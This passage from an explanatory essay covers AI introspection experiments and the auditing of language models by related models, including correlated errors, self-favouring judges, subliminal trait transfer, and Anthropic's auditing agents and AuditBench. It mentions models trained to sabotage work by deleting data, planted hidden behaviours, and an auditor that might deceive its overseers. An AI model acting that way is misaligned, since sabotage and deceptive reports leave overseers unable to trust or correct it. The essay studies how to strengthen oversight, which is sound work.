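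Singh and colleagues recognise that failing the test also wouldn't prove that a model lacks self-monitoring. A person can know that a tune is running through her head without knowing whether she heard it in a shop. A model might also pass just by recognising some telltale sign of an injection. But the test does undermine the specific claim that these models know when someone has altered their activations.

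Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) also found that models could detect an injection but often could not identify the concept, and tended to guess common ones. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) likewise describes detection as far more reliable than identification. Lindsey saw a milder version of this in Opus 4.1. When he injected random patterns at high strength, the model reported something in 9 of 100 trials, and the words it gave showed no discernible regularity.

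### How a network comes to say yes

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied the internals of Gemma3-27B, an openly available model, to find out what produces the answer. They found two groups of features, which they call gates and evidence carriers. Gates make the model answer no, and are most active when nothing has been injected. Evidence carriers are in earlier layers, just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, each sensitive to a few kinds of disturbance. Together they suppress the gates, and when they do so enough, the model answers yes.

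Interventions support this account. When the researchers reset the 200 strongest gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to values typical of an injection without injecting anything, the model falsely reported an injection in up to 25% of trials. Resetting the gates had much less effect on the model's ability to name the concept. When the researchers wrote the "yes" for it, its success rate fell from 57.7% to 46.2%. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and identification are largely separate.

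The results also count against the idea that injections merely push the model towards "yes". Suppose that there were one direction *d* for "yes", and that a pattern *v* triggered detection by matching it. The opposite pattern would then match *d* by

*d* · (−*v*) = −(*d* · *v*),

and would push towards "no". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily and injected the difference between them, first one way round and then the other. Both versions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs, which a single direction can't explain.

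In small models, the simple explanation does seem to hold. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that an injection raised Llama-3.1-8B's tendency to say yes almost identically whether the question was about injections or a plain falsehood (correlation 0.999). A fairer test avoids yes-or-no questions. The researchers disturbed one of several sentences and asked the model which one, or disturbed two and asked which disturbance was stronger. Models with two or three billion weights did better than chance, but those with one billion did not.

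Gemma gained the ability to detect injections only after the main stage of training. The version that had learned only to continue text claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also followed another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, through each stage of its training. After it was trained to imitate good answers, it still couldn't tell injections from normal trials. It learned to do so when its developers trained it on pairs of answers, one better than the other.

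Training may also hide a model's ability to detect injected concepts. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts, so they removed a direction in Gemma associated with refusing requests. At a fairly weak injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. In another experiment, they trained a single pattern and added it to the activations on every trial. Detection of new concepts rose by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Because the pattern is the same on every trial, it carries no information about whether there has been an injection. The rest of the network must have been able to detect the injections, so this training probably didn't create the ability.

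Macar and colleagues have shown that the reports are grounded and that the mechanism is more elaborate than a threshold on size, but not that it amounts to self-monitoring. A large set of detectors that switches off a habitual "no" could still be responding to anything irregular. Running the gaslight prompts on Gemma would show whether they suppress the same gates. If they do, Singh and colleagues' interpretation would look much stronger.

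### States that nobody planted

Researchers inject concepts into models only in experiments, so the alarm may have little to do with ordinary self-reports. There is some evidence of a connection, though. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report simple signals that arise naturally in the network, and found that the components that detect anomalies also help report these signals. The paper takes no position on whether models have privileged access before such training. It proposes testing whether the trained models have it by training a different model to predict the same reports.

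Lindsey found a more natural use of internal information. He showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then wrote the model's answer himself, for example "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident. But if he injected the pattern for bread into its activations as it read the sentence, it more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting a different word's pattern did not have this effect, nor did injecting the bread pattern after the answer.

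The model's answer therefore depended on a trace of what it had been about to say, as well as on whether "bread" suited the text, and Lindsey could make the answer wrong by inserting a false trace. This is privileged access to a past state, and the model used it to answer a question that didn't mention injections. The effect was strongest at a different layer from the one that worked best for detecting planted thoughts, so a model may have several narrow introspective abilities rather than one general one.

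If so, success at one kind of report is weak evidence about another, and each kind needs its own check. Barez and colleagues recommend testing a self-report by intervention. If a model says something drove its answer, changing that thing should change the answer. Claude's account of its addition would be easy to test this way. In the school method, the ones column passes a 1 to the tens column, so an error in adding 6 and 9 can make the tens wrong too. The model estimated the size of the answer and worked out the last digit separately, so disturbing the features for the last digit should mainly make that digit wrong.

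## Auditing a model with a model of the same kind

Disturbing a few features can test one explanation of how a model does one sum, but developers have to look for faults across far more conversations than people can read. So they give much of this work to language models, which search other models for wrong answers, bad habits or hidden aims. The auditor may come from the same company as its target, or even be a copy of the target. How much this matters depends on how often the two models overlook the same things.

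### A thousand faults and two auditors

Suppose that a model has 1,000 faults and that each of two auditors misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so about 10 faults escape. If they tend to miss the same faults, the probability is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share that each auditor misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.6, this comes to

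0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064.

Now 64 faults escape, although neither auditor has become less accurate. For auditors with different miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The table keeps the first auditor at 10% and varies the second.

| Second auditor | Share it misses alone | Correlation with the first | Faults that escape both |
|---|---|---|---|
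| Exact copy | 10% | 1 | 100 |
| Close relative | 10% | 0.6 | 64 |
| Weaker model, slightly alike | 30% | 0.2 | 57 |
| Weaker model, independent | 30% | 0 | 30 |
| Equally good model, independent | 10% | 0 | 10 |

A model that is much worse on its own can therefore be a more useful second auditor than a close relative of the first.

The auditors' reports don't reveal the correlation. One way to estimate the total number of faults is to multiply the lengths of the two auditors' lists and divide by the number of faults on both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations from two catches. If there are 1,000 faults and each auditor finds 900, independent auditors would have 810 in common, which gives the correct estimate of 900 × 900/810 = 1,000. With a correlation of 0.6, they would have 864 in common, which gives about 937. Together they would have found 936, so only one fault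 would seem to be left when there are really 64. The estimate is too low because the auditors tend to miss the same faults, and someone can detect the error only by knowing about some of the faults from another source.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people separately write programs to the same specification, a computer runs them all, and the majority's output counts as correct. The method is useful if the programs rarely fail on the same input. In two early experiments, researchers assumed this and treated an output as correct whenever two programs agreed, so they could easily have missed a shared mistake.

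Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and required each program to pass 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

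The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, at least two would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. Having the same teachers doesn't explain the difference, since one California program failed on all 323 inputs that one of the Virginia programs got wrong.

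Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding led to the wrong answer. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and other students checked for only one of the two.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be difficult for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and ordinary tests catch individual slips but miss the misunderstandings that programmers share. If that is right, then as similar auditors repeat their audits, the remaining faults will increasingly be those that all of them miss.

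The experiment covered one problem and short programs. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of describing it inaccurately.

In a later NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when the software must almost never fail. For example, if each of two programs fails once in 10,000 runs, independence implies that they fail together once in 100 million. An engineer would need about 300 million runs without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

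N-version programming used to be expensive because every extra version meant paying for the same work again. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying it again now that language models can write programs cheaply. But there is even less reason to expect independent failures in versions written by one model than in versions written by 27 students.

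### Wrong in the same way

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models on a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

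Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models that shared neither. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A wrong option may tempt any careful reader, or the official answer may be mistaken, so that two good models are both marked wrong for the same right answer. This could also partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy, but it probably doesn't explain why models from the same company agree more than models from different companies.

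Shared errors raise the score a judge gives. Suppose that a judge without an answer key marks an answer correct if it matches its own. Out of 100 questions with four options, the judge is wrong on 20 and the target on 30, including 15 that both get wrong. The judge gives credit for the 65 questions that both got right, plus any of the 15 on which they chose the same wrong answer. If they did so on a third of the 15, the target's score is 65 + 5 = 70, which is also its true score. If they did so on 60%, its score is 65 + 9 = 74. Kim and colleagues found that judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

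Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how far two models' agreement exceeds what their accuracy alone would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

For two models that are each right half the time on ten-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5/9 ≈ 0.28. If they in fact agree half the time, their similarity is 0.22/0.72, or about 0.31. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

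Nine judges then graded free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

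In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither shows that similarity causes the higher marks. To show that, researchers would have to make a model less like the judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

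### Judges of their own work

A judge can also grade its own answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues found that models rated their own texts above other texts that people considered equally good. The models recognised their own writing more often than chance, and those that recognised it better also favoured it more. This suggested that the models preferred a text because they had written it.

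Later researchers questioned the size of the effect. A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared each judge's scores with separate judgements of quality. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) add that a judge unable to answer a question may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote it.

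Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On reading-comprehension questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers an average 30% chance of being the better of two. It gave other models' wrong answers a chance about 6.5 points higher, so it wasn't favouring itself. But on general requests, Gemma-2-9B did favour its own inferior answers, by 23 points over comparable answers from other models. About half the results they re-examined were no longer statistically significant.

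The finding is little reassurance for anyone who uses models as auditors, because a wrong answer still passes the audit if the judge approves it through lack of knowledge rather than bias. A copy of the judge would probably approve it too.

Self-preference still appears in more recent tests. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had a panel of models rank one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by between 0.32 and 2.94 places on average. However, the results depend on the measure. One judge, Terra, looked harder on itself than any other judge when the researchers compared scores, yet it ranked its own answers above 93.7% of their competitors.

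A model acting as a judge can favour its own work without recognising it. If its standard for a good medical answer is that it lists every possible diagnosis, it will write long lists and also reward them. Hiding which model wrote each answer would not help, nor would replacing the judge with a related model that has the same standard. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured other models from their own family.

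### The same mistake under another name

A model may also overlook a mistake only because it appears in its own answer. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then had to continue.

Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after its own error)/(accuracy after the user's error).

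A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average blind spot for 14 models was 64.5%. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they left in what seemed to be their own replies.

The blind spot seems to be largely a product of training. Ordinary chat models learn from examples that rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and further training on 5,306 examples, many with corrections, reduced it by 76% in one model. Reasoning models, which learn to write out long workings before they answer, had little or no blind spot.

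An auditor can give the answer to a fresh copy of the model as somebody else's work, but this may miss most errors. When Tsui tried it with errors that models had made naturally, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Unlike many of the planted errors, which the model would never have made, these were errors it had already made and left uncorrected, so a copy was likely to repeat them. Some may simply have been very hard. Giving the same errors to an equally capable model from another family would show how much of the problem is difficulty and how much is shared error.

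### Traits in lists of numbers

Two models can also become alike in ways that no one reading the training data would notice. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported this effect and called it subliminal learning. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. This made the student more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. In their experiments, this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, and mostly failed otherwise.

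Their explanation is that training a student to imitate any of a teacher's outputs also moves its weights towards the teacher's. If the two started with the same weights, a change that makes the numbers they produce more alike tends to make their other behaviour more alike too. In a differently trained network, the same change would affect behaviour differently.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small addition to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A student that had learned a preference for wolves named them in about 50% of its answers with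 the training prompt and about 13% with no prompt.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect in a small model when they trained all its weights. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student in the control group, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those students. When the two had the same architecture but different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. The effect therefore doesn't require a common origin, but it is much stronger with one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer through numbers between two larger models from different families, although *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary prose can carry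 a trait from one architecture to another.

These experiments did not involve auditors, but they suggest two reasons for caution. Reading the training data is not enough to show that it is harmless, since neither a person nor a model would notice anything about cats in a list of numbers. A developer who fine-tunes an auditor on text from its target might also give the auditor the trait it is supposed to find.

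### Models on the audit team

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents that Anthropic built in 2025, which are language models that can use tools and work through a task by themselves. The first investigates a target model by talking to it, analysing data and looking inside its network. In one example, it confirmed its hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often. The second agent writes tests for particular behaviours, and the third searches for anything that might cause concern. Anthropic has used the agents to help audit its Claude 4 models.

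Anthropic has also run a blind test of a pre-deployment audit. It trained three models to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two normal ones. A person working with an auditing agent had to identify the saboteurs. Anthropic concluded that such an audit can catch an overt saboteur, but it had not trained these models to hide what they were doing. Someone who knew there were three saboteurs would also have had a one in ten chance of guessing all of them correctly.

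Other models research how to correct faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the behaviour significantly. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not targeted, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had used. Giving the agents ideas from experienced human researchers at the start did not improve the results.

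This is good evidence that models can improve related models when somebody has already worked out how to measure the problem. The extra benchmark could have exposed a method that worked only on the tests it was designed for, but not a fault that none of the benchmarks measures. The study's title sensibly limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures.

Sometimes a related model makes the measurement. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research is led by AI, and its own models made the ratings. If they overrate AI's contribution by the same proportion every month, the level will be wrong but the growth rate will be right. If newer models give the same work higher ratings than older ones did, some of the measured growth will be spurious. People could check this by rating a random sample of the work themselves.

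The main reason for using such auditors is scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. A model can read all of it and apply the same instructions each time. Developers can also give an auditor access to a target's weights and activations. Li and colleagues found that close relatives of a model describe its features better than other models do, but these relatives may also be the most likely to share its mistakes.

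### Checks that add independence

Shared error is a much greater problem when an auditor finds nothing than when it finds something. If an agent suspects that a model recommends bottled water too often, anyone can check by counting the recommendations, so it doesn't matter how the agent came to suspect this or whether the agent is a copy of the model. But if the agent reports no faults, there is nothing to count, and a second report from a similar agent adds little because that agent could miss the same faults.

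Researchers can test whether an auditor's clean reports are reliable by planting faults in models and checking whether the auditor finds them. Anthropic's AuditBench consists of 56 models that its developers trained to have hidden behaviours, so they know what an auditor ought to find. With two auditors, they could also count how often both miss the same behaviour, which would directly measure the correlation between their misses. Even a perfect score on all 56 models wouldn't rule out a miss rate of 5% on faults like these, because an auditor with that miss rate would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score (0.95⁵⁶ ≈ 0.06). Natural faults could also be harder to find than planted ones. The difficulty of the AuditBench models varies with how their developers trained them, so a score on one set of planted faults may not apply to another.

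Researchers can rely less on another model's opinion if they intervene on the network. If an auditor claims that a certain feature makes the target flatter users, a researcher can suppress the feature and see whether the flattery stops. But the auditor still chooses which features to test, and someone has to recognise flattery in the output. Intervening is therefore a good way to check an explanation, but it does little to reveal what the auditor has overlooked.

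A second auditor from a different model family should be less likely to miss the same faults as the first, although the results of Kim and Goel suggest that capable models from different companies are far from independent. The correlation between the faults the two auditors miss matters more than who developed them, and researchers can measure it by planting faults. Different developers may also look for different things. For example, Anthropic says that in its cross-evaluation exercise with OpenAI it focused on how models behave in difficult, high-stakes simulations, not on ordinary use.

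People can't review everything, but they can review a random sample of what the auditors approved. If a reviewer checks 300 approved answers and finds no faults, the share of faulty answers is probably below 1%, because at 1% the chance of finding none would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A sample of 300 will still usually miss rare but serious faults. The reviewer should include cases where the auditors agreed, because all their shared mistakes are among them. People also aren't fully independent of language models, which learned from human writing and may have picked up the same misconceptions as Knight and Leveson's students.

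Outside evaluators can add another kind of independence, especially if they work inside the company with full access. They have no product to release, and they can ask for tests that the staff did not choose and report results that the company would prefer not to publish. This is a strong reason to have them, because a developer otherwise decides which faults to look for and when to stop looking. They do less to reduce shared error if they rely on the same auditing model. An auditing model might also deceive people deliberately, which is a further reason for checks that do not depend on its own reports. An outside evaluator could plant some faults of her own, without telling the company or its auditors what they are, and count how many the audit finds.
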